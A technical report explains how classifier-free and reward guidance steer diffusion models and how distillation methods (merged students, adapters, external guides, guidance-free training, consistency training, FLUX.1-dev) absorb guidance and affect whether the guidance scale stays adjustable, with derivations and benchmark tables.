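# Distilling guidance and rewards into diffusion models, and the loss of the adjustable guidance scale

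## How diffusion sampling is steered by a separate guidance term

A diffusion model is a neural network that generates data, such as a picture or a movement plan for a robot, by starting from random noise and removing the noise in many small steps. Because the sample forms gradually, a developer can steer it by adding a guidance term to the calculation at each step. This term shifts the unfinished sample toward a text description, a class label or a high score from a reward model. A number called the guidance scale multiplies the term and sets the strength of the shift. A user can change the scale or replace the term without retraining the diffusion model.

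Guidance requires extra computation at every sampling step, so developers often use a form of distillation in which they train a new network, the student, to reproduce what the original model, the teacher, generates with guidance on. The student runs faster, but it has no separate guidance term that someone could turn up, remove or inspect, and often no adjustable scale either. What is lost depends on what the term is and where it enters the sampling.

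### Noise, denoising and the score

Training starts by spoiling data. Jiao, Chen and Li (2025), in *Towards a unified framework for guided diffusion models*, write the process as a chain: take a data point X_0, shrink it slightly, add a little Gaussian noise to get X_1, and repeat for N steps,

X_n = √(1 − β_n) · X_{n−1} + √β_n · W_n,

where β_n is a number between 0 and 1 and W_n is fresh standard Gaussian noise. After enough steps X_N is, for practical purposes, pure noise.

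To run the chain backwards, the sampler needs to know which direction leads from a noisy point toward more probable noisy points. That direction is the score, the gradient of the log-density of the noisy data:

s(x, t) = ∇ log p_t(x),

where p_t is the density of the data at noise level t. A sampler begins with pure noise and repeatedly moves the current point a short way along the score. The stochastic version (DDPM is the standard one) also adds a little fresh noise after each move; a deterministic version such as DDIM does not. With an exact score and small enough steps, both reproduce the distribution of the training data.

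Nobody can compute p_t for real images, but the network does not need it, because it is trained to predict the noise in a noisy example. The predicted noise is approximately −σ ∇ log p_t(x), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise (Ho and Salimans, 2022, *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*), so a noise predictor estimates the score up to a known factor. Other networks predict the clean image or a velocity. All these outputs are linear functions of one another, so a guidance formula for the score carries over to each of them (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025, *The Principles of Diffusion Models*).

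### From Bayes' rule to classifier-free guidance

Suppose a user wants samples that fit a condition c, say the label "malamute". Bayes' rule gives p_t(x|c) = p_t(x) · p_t(c|x) / p(c). Taking logarithms and then the gradient with respect to x removes p(c), which does not depend on x:

∇ log p_t(x|c) = ∇ log p_t(x) + ∇ log p_t(c|x).

The score of the conditional distribution is therefore the unconditional score plus the gradient of the log-probability from a classifier that predicts the label c from a noisy image x. Dhariwal and Nichol used this identity in 2021 to develop classifier guidance. They trained the classifier separately and multiplied its gradient by a scale w. When w = 1, the sum is the ordinary conditional score. A larger w gives the score of p_t(x) · p_t(c|x)^w, which favours images to which the classifier assigns the label c with high probability.

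The classifier is a nuisance to build. It has to work on images at every noise level, including ones that are almost entirely noise, so a standard pretrained classifier will not do. Ho and Salimans removed it by reading Bayes' rule in the other direction. The classifier gradient equals ∇ log p_t(x|c) − ∇ log p_t(x), a difference of two scores that a diffusion model can estimate by itself. Writing s_c for the prediction with the condition and s_u for the prediction without it, the guided score becomes

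s_u + w(s_c − s_u).

This is classifier-free guidance, or CFG. At w = 0, the sampler ignores the condition. At w = 1, the unconditional branch s_u cancels, leaving only s_c. Above 1, the formula extrapolates from s_u past s_c. One network learns both branches because training randomly replaces the condition with an empty placeholder. In Ho and Salimans's tests, dropping the condition 10% or 20% of the time worked about equally well, and 50% did worse. The scale w is used only in sampling, not in training.

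Ho and Salimans write 1 + w where the formula above has w, so their settings come out one higher in this form. They swept the scale on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and scored the samples in two ways. FID measures how far the statistics of generated images lie from those of real ones (lower is better), while the Inception score rewards images that a classifier recognises. Their results at 128 × 128 pixels with 256 sampling steps include these:

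| Guidance scale w | FID | Inception score |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (no extra guidance) | 7.27 | 82 |
| 1.3 | 2.43 | 158 |
| 2.0 | 7.86 | 298 |
| 5.0 | 21.53 | 421 |

A little guidance improves both numbers. Increasing it further makes the images more recognisable but less varied, and at w = 4 the colours are visibly saturated. The best setting depends on whether the user cares more about recognisability or variety. Ho and Salimans warned that losing diversity could do harm where part of the data is already underrepresented.

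The quality of the guidance term matters as much as its scale. Zhao and Schwing (2025), in *Studying Classifier(-Free) Guidance From a Classifier-Centric Perspective*, ran classifier guidance on one-dimensional data with two classes centred at +1 and −1. They kept the same unconditional model and starting noise and changed only the classifier. With a linear classifier at scale w = 1, a nontrivial share of the samples meant for one class ended up in the other. A nonlinear classifier produced entirely different sampling paths. With either classifier, raising the scale pushed the paths away from the classifier's decision boundary.

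Zhao and Schwing also found a gap between a directly trained conditional model and the sum of an unconditional model and a classifier. They attribute the gap to the original derivation's assumption that adding noise works the same way whether or not the label is known. But that assumption is true by construction when the noise doesn't depend on the label, so errors in the trained networks and the finite step size seem more likely to be the cause.

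The unconstrained networks used in CFG can also output a vector field that is not the gradient of any function, so s_c − s_u may not be the gradient of any classifier. Ho and Salimans note that an implicit classifier inspired their formula, but that trained networks need not contain one.

### Negative prompts

The unconditional branch acts as something to move away from. *Probability-Flow Distillation* (2026) makes this visible by rewriting the density that CFG aims at, at each noise level, as

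p_t(x|c) · [p_t(x|c) / p_t(x)]^(w−1).

The ratio in brackets is large for samples that are much more typical of the condition than of images in general. The algebra also allows denominators other than the distribution of images in general. *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design* (2026) formulates CFG for any target and reference distributions, with the unconditional distribution as the usual reference.

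A negative prompt describes something unwanted, such as "blurry", and the sampler feeds it to the network in place of the empty condition. The guided score becomes s_neg + w(s_c − s_neg), and every step moves away from blurry images. Ho and Salimans did not propose this, but they remarked that a score with a negative sign was unexplored and might find other uses. A negative prompt needs a second branch to compute s_neg. It also needs a scale above 1, because at w = 1 the s_neg terms cancel and the prompt has no effect.

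### An example with exact numbers

For a pair of Gaussian variables every quantity has a closed form. Let the condition y follow N(0, 1), a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and let x given y follow N(y, 1). Without knowledge of y, x follows N(0, 2). At zero noise the two scores are

s_c = y − x and s_u = −x/2,

so the guidance term is s_c − s_u = y − x/2. It pulls x toward 2y, the point at which the term vanishes. The guided score is

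−x/2 + w(y − x/2) = wy − (1 + w)x/2.

This is the score of a normal distribution with mean 2wy/(1 + w) and variance 2/(1 + w). For y = 1 and w = 1, the mean and variance are both 1, which matches the conditional distribution exactly. At w = 3, the mean is 1.5 and the variance is 0.5, so the samples lie further from the unconditional average than real data with y = 1 do, and they are more alike. The ImageNet table shows the same trade-off. As w goes to infinity, the samples converge to 2y.

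### Rewards in place of labels

A classifier is one kind of scoring function, and the same machinery accepts others: a model of human preference, a physics simulation, a predictor of how strongly a protein binds. Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Alignment in Diffusion Models with Reward-Guided Generation*, state the goal as a trade-off. Find the distribution q that maximises

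E_q[r(x)] − α · KL(q ‖ p),

where r is the reward, p is the distribution of the pretrained model and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far q has moved from p. The solution is the tilted distribution

p*(x) = p(x) · exp(r(x)/α) / C,

with C a normalising constant. To check it, substitute p* into the objective, which then equals α log C − α · KL(q ‖ p*). The divergence is never negative and is zero only when q = p*. A small α lets the reward dominate, and a large α keeps the samples close to the base model.

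At zero noise, the score of the tilted distribution is s(x) + ∇r(x)/α, which is again a base score plus a scaled guidance term. Setting r(x) = log p(y|x) and α = 1 recovers classifier guidance at w = 1, as Uehara and colleagues note. More generally, w corresponds to 1/α. In the Gaussian example, the reward is −(y − x/2)², up to a constant, and w = 3 means α = 1/3.

The reward applies to finished samples, while the sampler spends most of its time on noisy ones. Noising the tilted distribution to level t gives a density proportional to p_t(x_t) · exp(v_t(x_t)/α), where

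v_t(x_t) = α · log E[exp(r(x_0)/α) | x_t].

The average is over all the clean samples x_0 that could have produced the noisy x_t. Uehara and colleagues call v_t the soft value function. It estimates the reward that a partly denoised sample is likely to receive once it is finished. Steering with the exact v_t at every step would produce the tilted distribution, but in practice the exact v_t is unknown. A common shortcut is to use the diffusion model to predict a single clean sample from x_t, compute the reward of that prediction, and steer with the gradient of that reward.

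### Scaled guidance does not sample the tilted distribution

In *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*, Bradley and Nakkiran (2024) proved that neither DDPM nor DDIM, when combined with CFG at scale w, draws samples from the density proportional to p(x) · p(c|x)^w, and that the two interact with CFG differently. Zhao and Schwing call the belief that CFG samples from this density a popular misconception.

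To reach the tilted density, the guidance term at noise level t would have to be the gradient of the soft value function, log E[p(c|x_0)^w | x_t]. CFG instead supplies the gradient of w · log E[p(c|x_0) | x_t]. These differ because averaging p(c|x_0)^w is not the same as averaging p(c|x_0) and then raising the result to the power w, except when w is 0 or 1 or no noise is left. *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) makes the equivalent point that multiplying the noised distributions together does not give the noised version of their product. Lai and colleagues derive the exact condition under which the two would agree and find that it almost never holds. The same error arises when a reward gradient is scaled by an arbitrary multiplier.

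In the Gaussian example one can work out the size of the error. Take y = 1 and w = 3, and add noise of variance 1 without shrinking x. The tilted distribution, noised, has mean 1.5 and variance 1.5. The score that CFG supplies at this level belongs to a distribution with mean 1.8 and variance 1.2. Following such scores from pure noise down to zero noise, in infinitely fine steps, leads to these results:

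| Samples for y = 1, w = 3 | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Tilted distribution | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| CFG, stochastic sampler | 1.75 | 0.39 |
| CFG, deterministic sampler | 2 | 0.25 |

Both samplers overshoot. They use the same two scores and the same guidance scale w but produce different output distributions, so the scale alone does not determine the distribution.

According to Jiao and colleagues, it is still not known in general what distribution CFG samples from. But they proved that, for a broad class of data distributions, CFG lowers the average of 1/p(c|x) over the samples. Samples with a very small p(c|x) dominate that average, so the result fits the common observation that guidance mostly removes images that do not match the label. Bradley and Nakkiran instead describe CFG with a stochastic sampler, in the limit of small steps, as alternating between an ordinary denoising move for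 the conditional distribution and a sharpening move toward a tilted distribution whose exponent differs from w.

The mismatch is harmless for most users because they choose w by looking at the pictures. It matters more to anyone trying to infer the guidance term that shaped a model's output.

### Steering whole plans

The same construction works for behaviour. *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis* (Janner, Du and colleagues, 2022) introduced Diffuser, a diffusion model whose samples are trajectories. Each sample is an array with one column for each moment of the plan, containing the robot's state and action at that moment. Diffuser denoises all the columns together, so the end of a plan can shape its beginning, which is impossible with a model that predicts one moment at a time.

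Janner and colleagues trained two networks. The diffusion model learned which trajectories are plausible, from recorded behaviour and without any reward. A separate network J learned to predict the total reward, or return, of a noisy trajectory. Planning then proceeds as follows:

1. Observe the current state and fill the array with noise.
2. Let the diffusion model propose the mean μ of the next, slightly less noisy trajectory.
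3. Shift the proposal to μ + λΣ∇J(μ), where Σ is the variance of the step and λ is the guidance scale, and draw the next trajectory around it.
4. Overwrite the first state with the observed one, and repeat from step 2 until no noise is left.
5. Execute the first action of the plan, discard the rest and start again.

The target is again the tilted distribution, p(τ) · h(τ), where τ is a trajectory and h encodes what the user wants, such as a return, a goal, or a constraint. Janner and colleagues acknowledge that they sample it only approximately. Because only h depends on the task, one diffusion model serves many tasks. Users can also combine rewards by adding their gradients.

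Janner and colleagues tested this with a robot arm that stacks blocks. They trained one Diffuser on 10,000 demonstrations and changed only h between tasks. On a scale where 100 is perfect execution, Diffuser scored 58.7 for building any tower, 45.6 for building a tower in a prescribed order and 58.9 for rearranging blocks to match a reference. CQL, a reinforcement-learning method they trained for comparison, scored 24.4, 0 and 0. Diffuser had no such advantage on standard locomotion benchmarks, where the reward stays the same throughout. It averaged 77.5, against 77.6 for CQL and 78.9 for the best competitor. A separate guidance term is therefore most useful when the task changes after training.

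The design is still in use. *Flexible Locomotion Learning with Diffusion Model Predictive Control* (2025) describes a planner that applies a reward update after each denoising step, projects the trajectory back onto the set that the constraints allow, and finally picks the highest-scoring of several candidates. A user can replace both the reward and the constraints when planning.

### What guidance costs, and what developers remove

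CFG runs the network twice per step, once for each branch. A sampler with 256 steps therefore needs 512 network evaluations for one image. Ho and Salimans were candid about what this does to comparisons. With 256 steps their model beat the earlier classifier-guided model on FID, 2.43 to 2.97, but at 128 steps, which they considered the fair match for speed, it reached only 3.02. (A classifier can be much smaller than the diffusion model, so consulting one is cheaper than a second full pass.)

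Reward guidance adds a different kind of computation. When the reward applies to the model's guess of the clean sample, computing its gradient requires backpropagating through the reward model and then through the diffusion network that made the guess. This happens at every sampling step, and Lai and colleagues note that it can be computationally demanding. In planning, the whole procedure repeats each time the robot acts. Janner and colleagues listed slow planning as a limitation of Diffuser. They reduced the problem by starting each new plan from the previous one, which let them use a tenth of the denoising steps with little loss of performance.

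Developers have three different ways of cutting these costs, and the word "distillation" can refer to any of them.

- **Removing the second pass.** A student learns to output s_u + w(s_c − s_u) directly. The sampler still takes 256 steps, now with 256 evaluations. The separate unconditional branch is gone, and with it the place where a negative prompt would go.
- **Reducing the number of steps.** A student learns to cover in, say, four steps the distance for which its teacher needed 256. This does not by itself remove guidance: a four-step student that still ran both branches would need eight evaluations and could keep its scale.
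- **Absorbing a reward.** Further training changes the model's own distribution from p(x) toward the tilted one, so that nobody has to run the reward model during sampling. The number of steps can stay as it was. Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2023), in *Extracting Reward Functions from Diffusion Models*, describe the corresponding choice for planners: near-optimal behaviour can come from a base model steered by a reward network, or from an expert model trained on optimal trajectories, which needs no steering.

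A developer can make any one of these changes without the other two, or all of them in a single training run.

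## Training one network to output the guided prediction

In guidance distillation, a student learns to produce the guided prediction in one pass instead of two. Students that imitate guidance equally well can still differ in how much control they leave users. Most designs take the guidance scale as an input, so users can still change it. Some also leave the original network unchanged and put the guidance in a separate component that a developer can remove. In other designs, training overwrites the original weights, so only someone who kept a copy of the teacher can return to it.

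### The original method

Meng, Rombach and colleagues (2022), in *On Distillation of Guided Diffusion Models*, developed a procedure with two stages. Stage one merges the conditional and unconditional branches into one network, and stage two reduces the number of sampling steps. Each training iteration of stage one runs as follows:

1. Draw a training image x with its label or caption c, a noise level t and some Gaussian noise ε. Mix them into a noisy image z_t = α_t x + σ_t ε, where the noise schedule fixes α_t and σ_t.
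2. Draw a guidance scale w at random from a chosen range.
3. Run the teacher on z_t twice, with and without c, and combine the two predictions into the guided one.
4. Run the student on z_t once, with c and w as inputs.
5. Adjust the student's weights to bring its output closer to the guided prediction.

The loss is a weighted squared error. Write D_c and D_u for the teacher's two predictions of the clean image and D_student for the student's. Then

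L = E[ ω(λ_t) · ‖D_student(z_t, c, w) − (D_u(z_t) + w(D_c(z_t) − D_u(z_t)))‖² ],

where λ_t is the logarithm of the signal-to-noise ratio and ω decides how much each noise level counts. The training image only supplies a realistic noisy input. The target comes entirely from the teacher, so the student also learns the teacher's mistakes.

A diffusion network already takes the noise level as a numerical input. Meng and colleagues added the guidance scale w in the same way, using a Fourier embedding to turn it into a vector of sines and cosines that the network's layers use. The student starts with the weights of the teacher's conditional branch, and only the layers that process w are new. Meng and colleagues kept the scale adjustable because the best value often depends on the user's taste.

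For a fixed z_t and c, the target is a straight line in w with slope D_c − D_u, so the student only has to learn that slope in addition to the conditional prediction. This probably helps a single network cover a range of scales. But the architecture doesn't force the student's output to be linear in w, so the output may be wrong at scales outside the training range.

The training range thus determines which guidance scales will work. Meng and colleagues also write the scale as 1 + w. In this report's notation, they trained on w from 1 to 5 for ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, from 1 to 15 for ImageNet at 256 × 256, and from 3 to 15 for Stable Diffusion, an open text-to-image model. They saw little use in a broader range for Stable Diffusion because people rarely sample from the teacher outside the usual settings. That range leaves out w = 1, the setting without extra guidance, so sampling the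 student without guidance means using a scale it wasn't trained on.

### How well the student imitates guidance

Meng and colleagues reported image quality for the whole procedure, after stage two had also cut the number of steps. They compared one scale-conditioned student with a set of fixed-scale students, each trained for a single value of w. The FID scores for ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels were:

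| Guidance scale w | Teacher, 1,024 steps, two passes per step | Scale-conditioned student, 16 steps | Fixed-scale students, 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2.92 | 2.44 | 2.97 |
| 1.3 | 2.36 | 2.20 | 2.56 |
| 2.0 | 9.84 | 9.99 | 10.34 |
| 5.0 | 23.94 | 26.53 | 27.40 |

Keeping the scale as an input did not worsen results on this measure, but it lowered the Inception score at the strongest setting, w = 5. The teacher scored 225, the fixed-scale student 217 and the scale-conditioned student 204.

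These figures mix the effects of both stages. *Visual Generation Without Guidance* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) provides a cleaner measurement because it distills only the guidance and leaves the number of steps unchanged. For DiT-XL/2, a diffusion transformer, it reports an FID of 2.11 for both the distilled student and the guided teacher, compared with 9.34 for the unguided teacher. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, the student scored 8.16, compared with 7.87 for the guided teacher and 22.55 for the unguided one. One pass can therefore reproduce nearly all of the improvement from guidance, at least as measured by FID.

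Stage one saves a factor of two, but not always in sampling time. Meng and colleagues note that it lowers peak memory use instead in implementations that run the teacher's two branches side by side as a batch. The training was short, taking 3,000 updates with 512 images per batch for Stable Diffusion at 512 × 512 pixels.

Meng and colleagues also tried a student with separate conditional and unconditional outputs, which the sampler still combined. On CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, its FID (lower is better) was 20.1 at w = 1, even with 256 steps and two passes per step. The merged student scored 2.8 with 16 steps and one pass per step. They started by reducing the two-branch student's steps, so its poor result doesn't show that two branches are hard to distil in general, but it gave developers a practical reason to merge the branches first.

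### Guidance stored in all the weights

Meng and colleagues' student network has the same architecture as one branch of the teacher, plus layers that take the guidance scale w as input. Training changes every weight, so the rest of the network adapts to the new layers, and deleting them afterwards would not restore the teacher.

Training also does nothing to preserve the student's unconditional branch, because in the published algorithm only the teacher receives the empty condition. If the training range includes w = 1, the student approximates the teacher's conditional prediction at that setting. This is the closest a user can get to the original model without a separate copy of its weights.

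Full retraining also requires enough memory to update the whole network, and it must be repeated for every fine-tuned version of the model. These problems led researchers to freeze the original network and train a small add-on instead.

### Guidance stored in an external network

In *Plug-and-Play Diffusion Distillation*, Hsiao, Khodadadeh and colleagues (2024) left Stable Diffusion 1.5 unchanged and trained a second network, called a guide model. The guide receives the guidance scale, the noise level and the text embedding. It computes feature maps (arrays of intermediate values) and adds them to those in the second half of the frozen network. The training target is the same guided prediction that Meng and colleagues used.

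The design follows ControlNet, an earlier method for steering a frozen image generator with sketches or poses. The connections between the guide and the base network start at zero, so the combined network initially behaves exactly like the unguided conditional model.

Hsiao and colleagues built two versions of the guide. The full guide takes the noisy image as one of its inputs and has 361 million parameters, 42% of the base model's 859 million. The tiny guide does not use the noisy image and has 8 million parameters, about 1%. Each sampling step takes 67% of the arithmetic of ordinary guidance with the full guide and 51% with the tiny one.

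They trained on scales from 3 to 10 and then generated images for captions from COCO, a collection of captioned photographs. With 50 sampling steps, the FID scores were:

| Guidance scale w | Stable Diffusion with CFG | Full guide | Tiny guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 17.5 | 43.1 | 52.3 |
| 5 | 16.0 | 24.0 | 32.3 |
| 7 | 18.7 | 18.5 | 28.9 |
| 9 | 21.0 | 18.2 | 19.7 |

Both guides do well at the top of the guidance range and badly at the bottom. Hsiao and colleagues explain that at low settings the guide adds very little, so the results stay close to the unguided model's poor images. But the teacher produces good images at w = 3, so the guide must be supplying less guidance than the teacher uses at the same setting. A user who switches from CFG to the guide and keeps the old setting may get noticeably weaker guidance.

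At higher settings, people found it hard to rank the teacher's images against the full guide's. In a user study with 90 participants and about 1,800 votes, 56% of the votes went to the teacher and 44% to the full guide. The full guide's images tended to have stronger contrast, which some people like and others find unrealistic.

Disconnecting the guide restores the original Stable Diffusion, with its weights unchanged. Both branches still work, so a user can return to ordinary CFG at two passes per step. Because the guide is separate from the model, it can also work with other models. Hsiao and colleagues attached it, without further training, to three fine-tuned versions of Stable Diffusion (for watercolour, realistic and cartoon images) and report quality comparable to CFG.

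A separate guide is also easier to examine than a fully retrained student, which has no separate signal to plot directly. Hsiao and colleagues plotted the feature maps that the guide adds during sampling. In most layers, the additions are strongest in the early steps, when the overall structure of the image forms, and later concentrate on edges and fine detail. At least one layer follows the opposite pattern over time. Higher scales produce larger additions.

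### Guidance stored in small adapters

Jensen and Sadat (2025), in *Efficient Distillation of Classifier-Free Guidance using Adapters*, place the trainable parts inside the network. An adapter is a small module attached to an existing layer. If the frozen layer computes f(Z, t, c) from its input Z, the layer with its adapter computes

f(Z, t, c) + g(Z, w, t, c),

where g is the adapter and the only part that changes in training. The scale w enters through the adapters alone. In their DiT model, the adapters have 16 million parameters, while the full network has 676 million. Across their experiments, the adapters add between 1% and 5% to the size of the model, typically around 2%.

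Jensen and Sadat also changed the training data. Meng and colleagues trained the student on real images with added noise. In use, however, the student receives partly denoised images from guided sampling, and strong guidance produces images that adding noise to real ones rarely would. Jensen and Sadat therefore ran the teacher with CFG first, saved each intermediate image with its guided prediction, and trained the adapters on these pairs. This method needs no real images. For the text-to-image models, it used one sampling run for each of 500 captions.

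The FID scores of the result are close to those of CFG:

| Model | Without guidance | CFG, two passes | Adapters, one pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiT | 12.57 | 5.30 | 5.03 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 49.94 | 20.94 | 21.09 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 60.30 | 22.82 | 22.98 |

The adapters' slight advantage on DiT may come from applying a little less guidance than requested. Jensen and Sadat sampled at w = 4, which is strong guidance for this kind of model, and the adapters had slightly lower precision than CFG (0.80 against 0.83) and slightly higher recall (0.68 against 0.66), a pattern that slightly weaker guidance would also produce. Precision measures how many generated images resemble real ones, and recall measures how much of the variety of real images the model covers. Jensen and Sadat also found that FID changes less with the scale for the adapters than for CFG, which they present as an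 advantage because users don't have to choose the scale so carefully. It also means that the scale has a different effect as an input to the adapters than it had as a multiplier in CFG.

Full guidance distillation on the same DiT model scored 5.66. Training the adapters on noised photographs instead of saved sampling runs gave 5.54, so most of the improvement to 5.03 seems to come from the saved runs and only a little from the adapters. (This assumes that the full student also trained on noised photographs, as in the original method.) The adapters' clearer benefit is that they need less memory. Jensen and Sadat used them to distill Stable Diffusion XL, which has 2.6 billion parameters, on one consumer graphics card with 24 GB of memory, where full distillation ran out of memory.

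They also tested scales beyond the training range of 1 to 6. The fully retrained student produced unusable images at these scales, while the model with adapters still produced recognisable ones. The evidence consists of example images without scores, but it fits how the two students work. When the adapters receive an unfamiliar scale, the frozen base still contributes a sensible conditional prediction, which a fully retrained network doesn't have to fall back on.

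Removing the adapters sets g to zero in every layer and restores the original model exactly, including its unconditional branch. As with the external guide, this helps only people who receive the adapters and the model separately. A company that offers the model through a website can keep the adapters on and give users no way to remove them.

### Guidance-free training

All the methods so far need a teacher that already works with CFG. Chen and colleagues wanted to train a one-pass model from scratch, but nobody has a collection of real images drawn from the guided distribution. Photographs with captions are examples of the conditional distribution, and those without are examples of the unconditional one.

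Their method, guidance-free training or GFT, starts from the CFG formula, s_guided = s_u + w(s_c − s_u), and solves it for the conditional score:

s_c = (1/w) · s_guided + (1 − 1/w) · s_u.

The left side is something that ordinary data can teach. Write β for 1/w and put the student in the place of the guided score:

s_c = β · s_student + (1 − β) · s_u.

Training now treats the whole right-hand side as if it were an ordinary conditional diffusion model, and fits it to real images with captions. Once the mixture equals the true s_c, the student can have only one value,

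s_student = s_u + (1/β)(s_c − s_u),

which is the CFG prediction at w = 1/β. Chen and colleagues prove that this is the optimum when the network has unlimited capacity and data.

We can check this with the Gaussian example from the previous section. At x = 1 and y = 1, the conditional score y − x is 0 and the unconditional score −x/2 is −0.5. With w = 3, the guided score is −0.5 + 3 · 0.5 = 1. The mixture with β = 1/3 is then (1/3) · 1 + (2/3) · (−0.5) = 0, which equals the conditional score. The student therefore learns to output the guided score of 1, even though training never uses that value as a target.

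In practice, one network plays both roles. If ε_θ(x_t, c, β) is its noise prediction, ∅ is the empty condition and ε is the noise that the training procedure added, the loss is

‖β · ε_θ(x_t, c, β) + (1 − β) · sg[ε_θ(x_t, ∅, 1)] − ε‖².

The symbol sg stands for "stop gradient", which means that the second term counts as a constant when the weights are updated. This saves memory, and Chen and colleagues report that it also makes training more stable. To teach the network the unconditional prediction as well, the procedure replaces c with the empty condition 10% of the time, as CFG training does. Each update takes 19% longer than in CFG training.

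The network receives β as an input, so the user can still adjust the guidance scale. Training draws β uniformly between 0 and 1, which corresponds to guidance scales w = 1/β from 1 upwards. Half of the draws have w above 2, and a tenth have w above 10. The loss penalises errors less at high scales, which is a weakness. Because β multiplies the student's output, an error in that output is weighted by β² in the loss, so at w = 10 it adds a hundredth of what it adds at w = 1. The loss of Meng and colleagues compares the guided predictions directly and does not have this weighting. Even so, the curves that Chen and colleagues publish, which show the trade-off between variety and recognisability, look similar for GFT and CFG.

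They fine-tuned five existing models with GFT. VAR and LlamaGen are autoregressive models, which build an image piece by piece much as a language model builds a sentence, and MAR fills in masked pieces. For VAR and LlamaGen, the same formula applies to the scores that the network assigns to each possible next piece. The FID results were:

| Model | Type | Without guidance | CFG, two passes | GFT, one pass |
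|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiT-XL/2 | diffusion | 9.34 | 2.11 | 1.99 |
| VAR-d30 | autoregressive | 5.26 | 1.92 | 1.91 |
| LlamaGen-3B | autoregressive | 9.44 | 2.22 | 2.21 |
| MAR-B | masked prediction | 4.17 | 2.27 | 2.39 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | diffusion | 22.55 | 7.87 | 8.10 |

Fine-tuning took less than 5% of the computation of the original training. DiT-XL/2's FID fell from 9.34 to 2.22 after a single pass through the data. The differences between GFT and CFG are small and neither is consistently better, so they seem about equal in quality, but GFT needs half the computation to sample.

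Chen and colleagues then trained four smaller models from scratch, for as long as the corresponding CFG models. GFT had a better FID than CFG on DiT-B/2 (9.04 against 9.72) and LlamaGen-L (2.52 against 3.06), tied on MAR-B at 2.27 and did slightly worse on VAR-d16 (3.42 against 3.36). They chose small models because they lacked computing power, so it remains open whether a large commercial generator would train equally well this way.

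A GFT model is "guidance-free" only in how it is sampled, since the guidance is built into its weights. The network can still produce both predictions that CFG combines, the conditional one with β = 1 and the unconditional one with an empty caption. A user could therefore run normal CFG on a GFT model with two passes per step, and could even use a negative prompt in place of the empty caption. Fully distilled students lose this option because their training never includes the empty caption. However, fine-tuning with GFT overwrites the original model's weights, and a model trained from scratch has no original to return to.

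Since the optimum is the CFG formula at every noise level, GFT also inherits CFG's mismatch with the tilted distribution.

### Consistency training and the missing unconditional estimate

In *Beyond and Free from Diffusion*, Hsu, Kao and Balestriero (2025) tried to train a different kind of network, a consistency model, without a teacher. A consistency model maps any noisy point on a sampling path directly to the clean image at the end of the path, so it needs only one or two evaluations. It learns to give the same output for pairs of points on the same path, a noisier x_t and a cleaner x_r.

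A guided teacher makes such pairs easily: it takes x_t and moves it one guided step to x_r. Without a teacher, the pair has to come from a training image x_0. The procedure draws random noise z and sets

x_t = x_0 + t·z and x_r = x_t + (r − t)·z,

where t and r are the two noise levels. The noise z tells the network which way to go. For a single image it is a very rough signal, but averaged over the many images that could have led to the same x_t, it gives the right direction.

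That average includes only images with the given label. Suppose the data have two classes, centred at +2 and −2, and the network is learning the label "+2". Every training image with this label lies near +2, so the average points toward +2, which is the conditional direction. The unconditional direction would point toward the average over both classes, weighted by how likely each is to have produced x_t. An ordinary diffusion model trained without labels computes this second average. Examples labelled "+2" contain no information about the other class, so a consistency model trained only on labelled pairs does not learn s_u and cannot form the guidance term s_c − s_u.

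GFT avoids the problem by hiding the caption in some of its training examples. Hsu and colleagues mention earlier work on consistency models that does something similar: it trains the network as an ordinary diffusion model whenever the condition is hidden. They chose a different route, which they call invertible guided consistency training. They pick the target label independently of the source image that produced x_t. The noise z then belongs to a random image of any class, and on average gives the unconditional direction. For the conditional direction they pick a second image, x_target, which does have the target label, and compute

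z* = (x_t − x_target)/t.

The cleaner point becomes x_r = x_t + (r − t)[w·z* + (1 − w)·z], which has the same form as CFG. The network takes w as an input and learns to follow these guided steps.

The estimate z* only approximates the true conditional direction, which gives more weight to images of the target class that could plausibly have produced x_t, whereas z* weights all images of the class equally. The two agree when the noise is so strong that x_t contains almost no information about the original image. Hsu and colleagues use the guided pairs mostly at high noise and return to ordinary consistency training at low noise, which limits the error. The resulting guidance still differs from CFG, and the same w may not have the same strength in both.

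That affects how to read their comparison with a diffusion model that uses CFG with 18 network evaluations. The new method uses two:

| Data | Guidance scale w | FID, CFG | FID, guided consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 1.9 | 3.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 7 | 23.8 | 9.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 13 | 32.6 | 12.6 |
| ImageNet, 64 × 64 | 1 | 3.38 | 11.67 |
| ImageNet, 64 × 64 | 7 | 29.19 | 11.18 |
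| ImageNet, 64 × 64 | 13 | 29.03 | 13.37 |

CFG at w = 13 is far outside the settings that give good FID, so beating it there is less impressive than it looks from the scores. The new model's images do avoid the garish colours of strong CFG, and on CIFAR-10 its precision rises to about 0.8 at w = 13, while CFG's falls to 0.47. Without extra guidance, the new model is clearly worse, especially on ImageNet. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge the weak ImageNet results and describe their theory as informal. So far, the method has shown that a few-step model can learn an adjustable scale from data alone, on small images.

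### FLUX.1-dev and later open models

The best-known deployed case is FLUX.1-dev, a 12-billion-parameter text-to-image model that the German company Black Forest Labs released in August 2024. The company describes it as distilled directly from FLUX.1-pro, which it offers only as a paid service. The public code turns a guidance value into a sinusoidal embedding, much as Meng and colleagues did, adds it to the embedding of the noise level, and calls the network once per step. The example on the model card uses a guidance value of 3.5 and 50 steps, so one image takes 50 network evaluations, compared with 100 for ordinary CFG.

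FLUX.1-dev therefore separates the two savings that people often confuse. It has lost the second pass but still takes many steps, and its user can still change the guidance value. What the user cannot do is take the guidance out. The distillation is part of the main weights, and the teacher's weights are not public. The model card doesn't give the range of scales that the training covered either, so an outsider cannot tell whether a setting of 1 means "no extra guidance" or lies outside what the network learned. (Independent developers have since tried to reverse the distillation by further training.)

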